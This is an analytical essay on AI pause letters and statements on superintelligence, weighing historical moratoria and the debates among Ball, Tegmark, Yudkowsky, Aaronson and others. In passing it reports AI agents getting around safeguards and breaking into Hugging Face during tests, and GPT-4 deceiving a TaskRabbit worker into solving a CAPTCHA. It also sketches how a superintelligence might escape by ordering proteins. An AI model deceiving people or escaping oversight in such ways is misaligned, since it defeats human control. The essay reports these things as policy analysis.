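| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Wait of 60 days or more | About 2 months to automated AI research (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

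Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The model rests on guesses about how much AI will speed up AI research, an effect nobody has yet observed at full strength. The ranking of the measures is more credible than the exact numbers because it follows from how each measure works. A waiting period applies to every new model and so slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI, and a cap slows the research directly, while delaying a training run does neither. Even a joint pause on large training runs would therefore achieve little today if every company continued its research. A pause would have held back more of what drove progress in 2023, when AI did far less of that research.

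Gould and Bostock add that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" and that his waiting periods would not provide it. Only the cap would come close, by adding a year. Larsen and Dean expect even that to be too short, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

### Earlier pauses

The Future of Life Institute's letter states, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", and a footnote gives human cloning as one example. Defenders also often cite recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms.

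The DNA moratorium began with an open letter in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or combine their DNA with that of tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year. The first halt lasted about seven months, close to the length of the pause FLI wanted in 2023.

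The moratorium that Berg's group called for is good evidence that a short voluntary pause can hold and produce rules. But the group had advantages that the Pause Letter's signers lacked. They named specific experiments, whereas the Pause Letter didn't define "more powerful". Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants, which gave governments a simple way to enforce the guidelines. No company was yet earning billions from the technique. Most importantly, several of the signers gave up their own experiments, whereas few of those who signed the Pause Letter were in a position to train a successor to GPT-4. Most of the feared hazards later turned out to be small, and regulators relaxed the rules, so we can't tell whether the moratorium prevented a disaster.

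After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and there is no credible report that anyone has cloned a person. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to cost, but cost is a poor explanation. A company in Texas clones pet dogs for around $50,000, while Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Hardly anyone wants a cloned child, early attempts in animals mostly failed, and a country that forgoes cloning loses neither money nor military strength. Many people do want powerful AI, and a country that forgoes it could lose both. Norms can also fail when someone has a motive to break them. A broad scientific consensus against editing babies' genes deterred almost everyone, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sent him to prison.

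The Autonomous Weapons letter of 2015 led to a dispute over whether a ban that some people could evade would still be worthwhile. Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that no letter or treaty could stop people from building armed robots, since the parts were cheap and the software would come from ordinary civilian work. He wanted engineers to concentrate on making such robots behave ethically, perhaps better than soldiers do. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh replied in the same magazine that a ban has to prevent an arms race between armies and mass production by manufacturers, but does not have to stop every tinkerer. They said earlier treaties, such as the one on chemical weapons, had achieved something similar.

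Ten years later, countries had still not agreed on such a ban, and both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Ackerman correctly predicted that the weapons would spread, but they spread without a ban, so we do not know whether a ban would have slowed them down.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had the stronger argument about weapons, because a treaty that prevents nine tenths of the killing is well worth having. The same reasoning supports a six-month pause, since one developer cheating to build a slightly better GPT-4 would not have ruined it. It is harder to apply to the Superintelligence Statement, which Russell and Tegmark also support. Many of its signers fear that one uncontrolled superintelligence could end civilisation. If they are right, a prohibition that holds in nine countries out of ten only postpones the disaster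 until the tenth succeeds. Such a prohibition would need much stricter inspection than the chemical weapons treaty, or would have to last only until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely.

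## Are the short statements too vague?

The Pause Letter contains many details that critics could attack, including the length of the pause, a threshold and a demand for verification. The later Extinction Statement and Superintelligence Statement contain far fewer. Each is one sentence long, and critics complained that statements this short commit nobody to anything.

Organisers can hardly avoid criticism, since engineers will find cases where a stated threshold fails, and a statement that gives only an aim, with no threshold or date, will leave critics asking what anyone is supposed to do about it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes another drawback of being specific. He declined to sign the Pause Letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now calls that reaction a mistake, because opponents have spent years using the letter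 to claim that anyone who worries about AI must want a pause.

One test of whether a statement is empty is who refuses to sign it. The company heads who signed the Extinction Statement went on building more powerful models, so it can't have committed them to much. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Superintelligence Statement, and that none did. Some may have refused because they found it vague, but they would have risked little by signing a meaningless statement.

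### The argument over the Superintelligence Statement

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the Superintelligence Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any policy that put it into effect "would not feel nice to sign". Somebody will build superintelligence as soon as it is possible unless the whole world coordinates to prevent it, and Ball thought such coordination would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

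Krishnan's label doesn't fit the text. The preamble praises "innovative AI tools", and the prohibition covers only AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. Mowshowitz points out that Krishnan didn't expect such AI any time soon, in which case the prohibition would stop very little for years. The label is more plausible as a prediction about how the prohibition would be enforced, because companies don't separate their work on superintelligence from their other AI work. An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post objected that people don't agree on what superintelligence is, let alone on what counts as work on it rather than on AI in general. A signer who commented on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* also doubted that anyone could separate the two, but concluded that the statement should have prohibited human-level AI as well.

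Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can state an aim first, find out how many others share it, and then work out the plan. He disputed Ball's guess about what the plan would look like and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz added that a policy of building superintelligence at the first opportunity wouldn't feel nice to sign either.

Ball went too far in claiming that only an unchecked global body could enforce a ban on superintelligence. The inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons treaty can demand access to factories, but they command no army and answer to the treaty's members. A commenter on Tegmark's post noted that the DNA moratorium of the 1970s didn't need a law. But part of Ball's objection remains unanswered, because a ban on superintelligence would need much more intrusive inspection, and none of his opponents explained who would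 keep the inspectors in check.

Ball then narrowed his complaint to the statement's condition, which he summarised as "until proven safe". He didn't see how existing research could continue under it, and wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had imagined that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Kokotajlo had signed because he thought the statement was "basically common sense", and said it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

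Ball's preference for a permanent ban looks odd, since it would block more research than a temporary one. Perhaps he thought that no official would try to enforce a permanent ban, whereas a conditional ban gives somebody the power to decide who has met the condition. His summary was also stricter than the statement itself. The signers want a scientific consensus on safety, and scientists reach a consensus about medicines without proving that they are harmless. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but would accept a low enough risk.

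Tegmark compared the statement to the demand for a ban on child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that governments can implement limits on child labour far more easily than limits on superintelligence, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of superintelligence.

Tegmark's comparison with child labour justifies making a demand before drafting the law, but it doesn't show that anyone can draft this one. A factory inspector can see a child at a loom, but can't tell by looking at a half-trained model that it will become a superintelligence. Child labour law also took a long time to work out. Britain barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819 but appointed no factory inspectors until 1833. The delay was terrible for the children, but Parliament could still correct its mistake. People who think superintelligence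 might kill everyone can't count on having fourteen years to improve a weak law.

### Does the law need a definition?

Ball and Tegmark took up the question again in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. According to Shapira's transcript, Ball asked listeners to imagine a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous. He feared that a law against superintelligence would ban it anyway, perhaps because officials had decided that GPT-6 was acceptable and GPT-7 was too frightening.

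His example may fall outside the statement's definition, because a brilliant mathematician and lawyer might not outperform everyone at persuasion or strategy. But a developer has to know whether a project is legal before finishing it, and would have to rely on a flawed proxy such as training compute.

Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them, much as drug companies have to convince the US Food and Drug Administration. He said that the builder of a nuclear reactor must likewise show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

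This largely answers the objection about definitions, but Ball noticed that Tegmark was now defending a different proposal, a licensing system for powerful AI in general. Ball expected that politicians would soon give the regulator other things to prevent, such as job losses, and that threatened industries would use the regulator to block useful technology. In his closing statement, he said Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban that FLI had called for. Nathan Labenz, who had signed the statement and republished the debate as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, conceded part of this. He dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, and took the popularity of the comparison as a sign that turning the statement into good policy would be hard.

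The FDA also decides mainly what companies may sell, whereas the signers want to prohibit development. A drug company can make a new compound and try it on a few volunteers. But a small trial protects the public only if the harm stays within the trial, and many signers fear that a superintelligence would escape from its test. Tegmark recommended the FDA's approach with the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is that it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few were American, because the FDA had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, so the real history supports his argument better than his figure does.

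Ball's objection about research is the hardest to answer. He argued that scientists would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, which would give it a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. Tegmark cited a calculation he made with three students, which found that a leading method of controlling superintelligence would fail 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Scientists can therefore find evidence against a control method without building a superintelligence, but it is harder to see how an encouraging calculation would persuade the field to go ahead.

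The two men also disagreed about the danger. When asked for the probability of a catastrophe without further regulation, Tegmark put it above 90 per cent and Ball at around 0.01 per cent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Someone whose estimate is close to Ball's will see a carelessly worded ban as a serious loss for almost no benefit, while someone closer to Tegmark's will tolerate a good deal of careless wording.

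### Who would lift the prohibition?

The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute's text doesn't specify who would decide when each condition is met.

This hardly matters at present, because so many AI researchers see a serious chance of disaster that no reasonable person could claim a consensus on safety. But if 80 per cent of researchers were one day confident and 20 per cent afraid, somebody would have to decide whether that was broad enough, and whether scientists employed by AI companies should count. Including them would let people with shares in the product help to approve it, while excluding them would leave out many of those who know the systems best. Tegmark's independent experts would not be allowed a financial stake,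 which settles who sits on the panel but not how many of them must agree. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science backed by about thirty governments, is the closest existing equivalent to such a panel. However, it summarises evidence and does not approve products, and critics might object that its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the statement.

The condition is also stricter than it first appears. The signers want scientists to agree that the work "will be done" safely, not just that a design is safe, and that is partly a forecast about the builders. Few inventions have come closer to meeting both of FLI's conditions than Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. About 1.8 million children took part in a trial in 1954, and Americans celebrated when scientists announced the following April that the vaccine was safe and effective. The scientists were right about the vaccine, but one manufacturer,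 Cutter Laboratories, made it badly. Within weeks, doctors found that some of its batches contained live virus. These batches paralysed about 200 children and killed ten.

"Strong public buy-in" leaves open which public has to agree. FLI polled Americans, though a superintelligence would affect everyone. Poll figures are also easy to overstate. In the debate, Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone in FLI's poll who hadn't asked for fast development. Companies can also try to sway public opinion. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying "We need to sell the public on AGI" (AI with human-level general abilities) so that an angry public wouldn't stop them from building it. The statement doesn't specify whether consent won by an advertising campaign would count.

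A referendum would give a clearer answer than a poll, but the answer may be unwelcome. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent voted against it, and it never opened. One commenter on Tegmark's post, who had signed the Extinction Statement, would happily have signed FLI's statement if it had contained only the first condition. The commenter's reason for not signing was that they did not want polls or a referendum like the one on Brexit to settle such a decision. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, had criticised the Extinction Statement partly because they wanted a wider public debate. They asked whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". FLI's second condition addresses that question but does not specify how to measure public support.

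Defenders could reply that legislatures would decide both matters. A parliament that passes a ban can also repeal it, so the two conditions would serve as advice about when to do so. This reading is sensible, but it gives the signers less protection than they asked for, because lawmakers who feared that a rival country was about to win could lift the ban with neither condition met.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Most technologies on the reader's list clearly had not, and cars would probably have failed on safety alone. But some narrower projects have come close. After the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT in 1976. A board of local citizens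 heard evidence from scientists for months and recommended letting the work resume with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. So the conditions are not impossible to meet, but the scientists in Cambridge could point to experiments on bacteria in secure laboratories, and Salk to his trial. Nobody has suggested a comparable source of evidence for superintelligence that would satisfy both Ball and the people who fear it most.

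### "Risk from AI" and "pace"

The Extinction Statement calls on the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". Lazar and colleagues called this phrase ambiguous. It suggests a machine that goes rogue, but it could also cover a "rogue human" who uses AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously.

Someone who fears either kind of disaster can honestly sign, just as someone can call for fewer road deaths whether they worry about drunk drivers or faulty brakes. The ambiguity causes more trouble when governments choose remedies. To stop people from making a pathogen, governments can require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, a policy that Ball worked on in the White House. This would do little about a model that hacks its way out of a test. Some remedies for one danger could make another worse. Keeping the best models inside a few trusted companies would make them harder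 for terrorists to get, but it could also help powerful people use the technology to gain more power, which worried Lazar and colleagues most.

The wording of the Pacing the Frontier letter is equally open to interpretation. Axios described the signers' aim as a framework capable of "throttling" AI development, and Fortune (2026) wrote of tools to slow it down. Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then (Hyperdimensional, *That Untravell'd World*), signed the letter. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". The two men could support the same tools and still want to use them very differently.

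Nate Soares thought another phrase, "address emerging risks", had two meanings. He suspected that readers would think of models that escape their enclosures and hack companies, while some signers were thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved, because a plainer version that mentioned stopping would have lost many signatures. Drake Thomas of Anthropic found the same passage "a little vague" but signed anyway. He listed what he would do with the extra time, including independent audits of AI companies and better ways to see what happens inside a model.

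Ball's signature is less of a reversal than it seems. In 2025 he objected to a ban that nobody had explained how to enforce, and in 2026 the employees asked for work on how to enforce a slowdown. But tools for pacing AI development worldwide would also need inspectors, so his earlier question about who would control them applies to the letter he signed.

Supporters of a general letter fill in the details themselves. The New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the employees' letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026) and called in the same statement for mandatory rules, which the employees had not requested. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would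 cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. There is no agreed way to compare those two speeds, so people would still argue about when even this more specific demand had been met.

### What a list of names can reveal

The best defence of a vague statement is that it creates common knowledge by letting people see how many others agree with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model helps explain why this might be useful. Granovetter wanted to understand why one crowd riots and another with almost the same opinions does not. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

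Suppose ten researchers all think companies should not rush to build superintelligence. One will say so alone, but each of the other nine will speak only if at least two others do. When the first researcher speaks, the other nine see only one speaker, so none of them joins in. An outsider would wrongly conclude that only one of the ten is worried.

Now suppose an organiser collects the names privately and publishes them all at once. Each of the nine will appear beside nine others, more than the two they need, so all ten sign without anyone changing their mind. The silence could also have ended without a letter if just one of the nine had needed only one other speaker. That person would have followed the first, and the remaining eight would then have seen two speakers and joined them.

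The organiser still has to convince the nine that they won't end up alone. Tegmark suggested that people who worry about their employer's reaction could email him "I'll sign this if N others from my company do" and choose their own number. If twelve employees each ask for ten others, all twelve can sign, but if only eight write in, none of them signs. Someone at a leading company had told Tegmark they would have signed if not for the professional consequences. The OpenAI employee who commented on his post did not expect colleagues who signed to face any, and knew of nobody who had felt pressure after signing a petition for the Californian safety bill SB 1047.

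Unlike a private poll, a public list also lets each signer know that the other signers can see it. If a pollster told each of the nine in confidence that the others agreed, each would still have to wonder whether the others had been told and whether they would speak.

But the list shows agreement only on the words that people signed. Suppose that three of the ten researchers never want superintelligence, four want independent tests first, and three want a delay of a year or two. All ten can sign a sentence against rushing, but at most four prefer the same policy. The signers of the Superintelligence Statement may be similarly divided. According to Tegmark, the retired admiral Mike Mullen was mainly concerned about losing control, Steve Bannon about workers who would depend on handouts, and many faith leaders about human dignity. If engineers learned to control a superintelligence reliably,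 that would resolve Mullen's main worry but not Bannon's. The coalition could therefore split as soon as scientists agreed that the technology was safe, much as the signers of the MisAnthropic Statement could split over what Anthropic should do next.

Granovetter's model also applies to people who join a riot only because everyone else has. Some of the nine researchers might sign because they had always agreed but were afraid to say so, and others because famous names made it comfortable to go along. Readers of the list can't tell the two groups apart. The organisers could learn more by sending the same people a specific plan and counting how many sign that too.

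## Do the letters ask for too little?

Some of the letters' harshest critics think the danger is greater than the signers admit. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been warning about superhuman AI for about twenty years when the Pause Letter appeared. He had signed the mild research letter of 2015 but refused to sign the Pause Letter. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that he respected the signers and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that they were "asking for too little".

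### Yudkowsky's case for a halt

The Pause Letter's signers worried about "human-competitive" AI. Yudkowsky worried more about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance when that will be, so a laboratory might pass that point without noticing.

He argued that if developers build a superhuman AI system under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Developers do not know how to make an AI system care about people or other living things, he wrote, though in principle they might learn. He expected the system to pursue something else and to use the atoms we are made of for that. People would lose a conflict with it, as a ten-year-old loses to a strong chess program. Keeping it on a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and the system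 could use this service to build what it needed.

He thought six months was too short. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 took more than sixty years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause would provide one sixtieth of those thirty years. He also thought the first attempt would have to succeed, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it, as engineers normally do. He saw no serious plan for getting it right the first time. OpenAI hoped that a future AI would work out how to make AI safe, and he thought DeepMind had no plan at all.

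Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

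Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, and that states should announce in advance that they would accept the risk of retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

A falling cap on computing power could not by itself sustain such a long halt. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap that started at GPT-4's level would have to fall to only about ninety operations after thirty years. States would also have to stop most research into better methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to halt dangerous advances, including the research behind them, while letting people keep today's safe applications.

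### What the argument depends on

Most critics attacked Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone would die. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, wrote that the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to his children's deaths had "a few too many gaps". He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity, and did not see why the first story was so much more likely. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* accepted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but called it "absolutely insane" for people who, like the commenter, put it below 20 per cent.

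The plan can be justified without near-certainty of extinction. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill five billion people and extinction would kill eight billion. A halt would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than five eighths of the increase in the chance of nuclear war. For example, a halt that cut the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 10 per cent would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of war by less than 16 percentage points. But even someone certain of extinction should reject the plan if the halt would fail anyway.

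The plan therefore depends heavily on whether countries would obey without anyone having to bomb a nuclear power. The same commenter called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Another replied that China's leaders do not want to die either and might join the agreement. Defenders of the plan also cited Israel's air strikes on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981, which Yudkowsky had mentioned himself, and on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007. Neither strike led to a wider war, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are poor guides to what China would do.

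The thirty-year estimate is the weakest part of the argument. For much of AI's history, computers were far too slow for today's methods, so that history is a poor measure of how long safety research should take. MIRI's own experience gives pessimists some support. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". But one small institute's failure does not show that a much larger field would fail, especially now that researchers can test their ideas on capable models.

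Dario Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Lifland and his fellow forecasters doubt that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Yudkowsky's objection that the Pause Letter's six months is far too short would still hold if the work took three years rather than the thirty he suggests.

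Yudkowsky's claim that we get only one attempt is also open to dispute. Richards and colleagues expected a series of checkpoints at which people could notice the danger and intervene, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a failure that everyone survived. Yudkowsky could answer that experience with systems too weak to defeat us doesn't show whether our precautions will work on one strong enough to do so. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out learning something useful from earlier failures.

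### Aaronson's four questions

In the same week as Yudkowsky's article, Aaronson published a blog post arguing that anyone who wants to stop scaling AI should have "a coherent reason". He did not think the case for extreme caution was absurd, and wrote that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough for him to support a pause. He acknowledged that the letter was presumably aimed at OpenAI more than anyone else, but said he was speaking only for himself.

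He asked the signers whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet, since terrible people were likely to misuse those too. He asked why they wanted six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Finally, he asked whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until about a week earlier. He argued that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, GPT-5 should be safer, and that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too clever, the signers should admit it.

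Aaronson thought that people who shared Yudkowsky's view could answer all four questions. They would say that AI, unlike the printing press, could become to us what we are to orangutans. They would call six months far too short but better than nothing, and would consider it safe to resume once we understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will not do anything bad. They would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive. Aaronson did not accept this position, but he found it consistent.

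His question about stupidity is easier to answer than it looks, because a model can become more capable without becoming correspondingly more reliable. That can make it more dangerous, just as a car is more dangerous with a bigger engine and the same brakes. The signers also disagreed with one another, so a sceptic and an alarmist could both sign without contradicting themselves.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the letter, gave several examples of danger when it answered its critics. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant for finding medicines could design new biochemical weapons. Testers had prompted GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. Somebody had died by suicide after conversations with what FLI called "a GPT clone". The letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. None of these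 cases involved such a system, so the pause would not have prevented any of them.

FLI's staff had a better answer to the question about the printing press. Several companies want to build AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, and FLI saw no law of nature that would prevent it. No earlier invention threatened to rival people so broadly. FLI admitted it might be wrong about this, but did not explain how such a system would cause a catastrophe.

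FLI conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", which is a reason for a longer pause. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is a reason against a longer one. Neither point explains why six months is right. FLI mainly hoped that the pause would "channel the political will" for those measures, which is a reasonable aim for a first step.

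A friend who had signed gave Aaronson a more modest reason. Academics had started writing papers on ChatGPT's safety, and then GPT-4 came out a few months later and made their work obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. But the friend had a serious point. If each study takes longer than the gap between models, safety research will always be about the previous model.

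The most serious gap in FLI's answers is the lack of any condition for ending the pause. The letter asks for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Without such a condition, a pause could expire after six months with the danger still in place, or continue indefinitely while people waited for everyone to feel safe.

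Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, thinks people worry too much about a halt that never ends. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping AI too little is far more dangerous than stopping it too much, and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worriers to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She may be too confident that development would resume, since Austria has left its finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf switched off for nearly fifty years. But people can reverse a halt that lasts too long, unlike extinction.

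### Two ways for six months to be wrong

Andrew Ng and Yudkowsky both thought that a six-month pause was the wrong demand. Ng thought the laboratories should not stop at all, and Yudkowsky thought they should not start again until somebody had solved the problem. They could both be right that six months was wrong, but their agreement does not settle whether the laboratories should pause for longer or not at all.

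Opponents of regulation can't use Yudkowsky's criticism of the Pause Letter to support carrying on with AI development. Nor can they use the overhang, the progress that builds up during a pause. If a six-month halt to training causes no lasting delay because research continues, Ng can conclude that the halt is pointless, while Yudkowsky can conclude that research must stop too. Which of them is right depends on how great the danger is and how long it would take to deal with, and showing that six months is a poor choice doesn't settle either question.

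### Signing a text you would have written differently

Soares, who then ran MIRI, signed the Pause Letter, although Yudkowsky would not. Soares also signed the Superintelligence Statement in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels between very similar people. Mowshowitz signed the Superintelligence Statement for the same reason.

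A signer who thinks like Soares compares the text with the likely alternative, which is usually silence or a set of rival statements. If ten groups that oppose building superintelligence each insist on their own wording, the public sees ten small groups and may not notice how much they agree. A commenter on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reasoned similarly in reply to the signer who also wanted human-level AI prohibited. The commenter wanted that too, but thought too few people agreed on it yet, and that this statement had the narrower purpose of showing how many people opposed superintelligence under present conditions.

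Yudkowsky objected that the Pause Letter's weak demand could mislead people. He wrote that people first hearing about the danger should not "be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". His worry is reasonable, because people judge a danger partly by the remedy that experts propose. A patient whose doctor prescribes a day in bed will probably assume the illness is minor. A flawed letter can also keep causing trouble for years, as Mowshowitz came to believe the Pause Letter had.

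The Superintelligence Statement carries less of this risk because its prohibition has no end date and lasts until its conditions are met. Soares gave up less by signing it than Yudkowsky would have by signing the Pause Letter. But a stronger demand loses some signers. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark points out that the Extinction Statement was signed both by people who want to build superintelligence carefully and by people who want nobody to race towards it, while the Superintelligence Statement separated the two groups.

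One commenter on the *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* post objected to this division. The commenter wanted ambitious global coordination and safety work in case coordination failed, but did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. A person can hold all three views and still fear superintelligence as much as Tegmark does.

### What governments asked for in 2026

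On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, a group of governments published their own call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. Most are presidents or prime ministers, and a few are foreign ministers. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Other leaders could still sign, but at publication the list included neither the United States nor China.

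The leaders write that AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make three requests:

| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks |
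| Governments and regional organisations | Develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation |
| UN member states | Build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds |

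The call does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a pause. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears, its main weakness is that its safeguards could come too late. Testing before deployment happens after a company has built the system, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. A meeting of states after AI has crossed a threshold would also be too late if the system were already beyond control.

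FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded a week later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He called the proposed international institution and an offer by AI company heads to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more". Citing the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, he wrote that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States, and warned them not to shield companies from liability.

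His colleague Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, had gone further four days earlier. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) demanded that every country immediately halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also called for licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Brakel demanded only a limit on the use of recursive self-improvement, which could allow companies to continue some of the work.

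Brakel answers Aaronson's questions better than FLI did in 2023. He identifies a particular activity as dangerous, cites increasingly serious incidents to explain the urgency, and gives a condition for lifting the limit. But he doesn't say who would decide that the research had made recursive self-improvement safe, a gap the Pause Letter also left.

Moderate wording is supposed to win over governments that would reject a halt. The September call won over twenty governments, which a call for a halt might not have done. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are, did not join at the start, and according to Aguirre's account of that week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opened with another moderate aim, advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely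 available to all".

### Tools first or a halt first?

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for even less than Brakel did, since it called for tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown yet. Soares complained that the employees behind it were "softpedaling". The blog of his institute, MIRI, was warmer. It listed the calls by company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown among the events that led it to announce that "the global conversation on AI has begun". Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about the danger of extinction, but he praised the employees for separating the groundwork for a slowdown from a demand to begin one.

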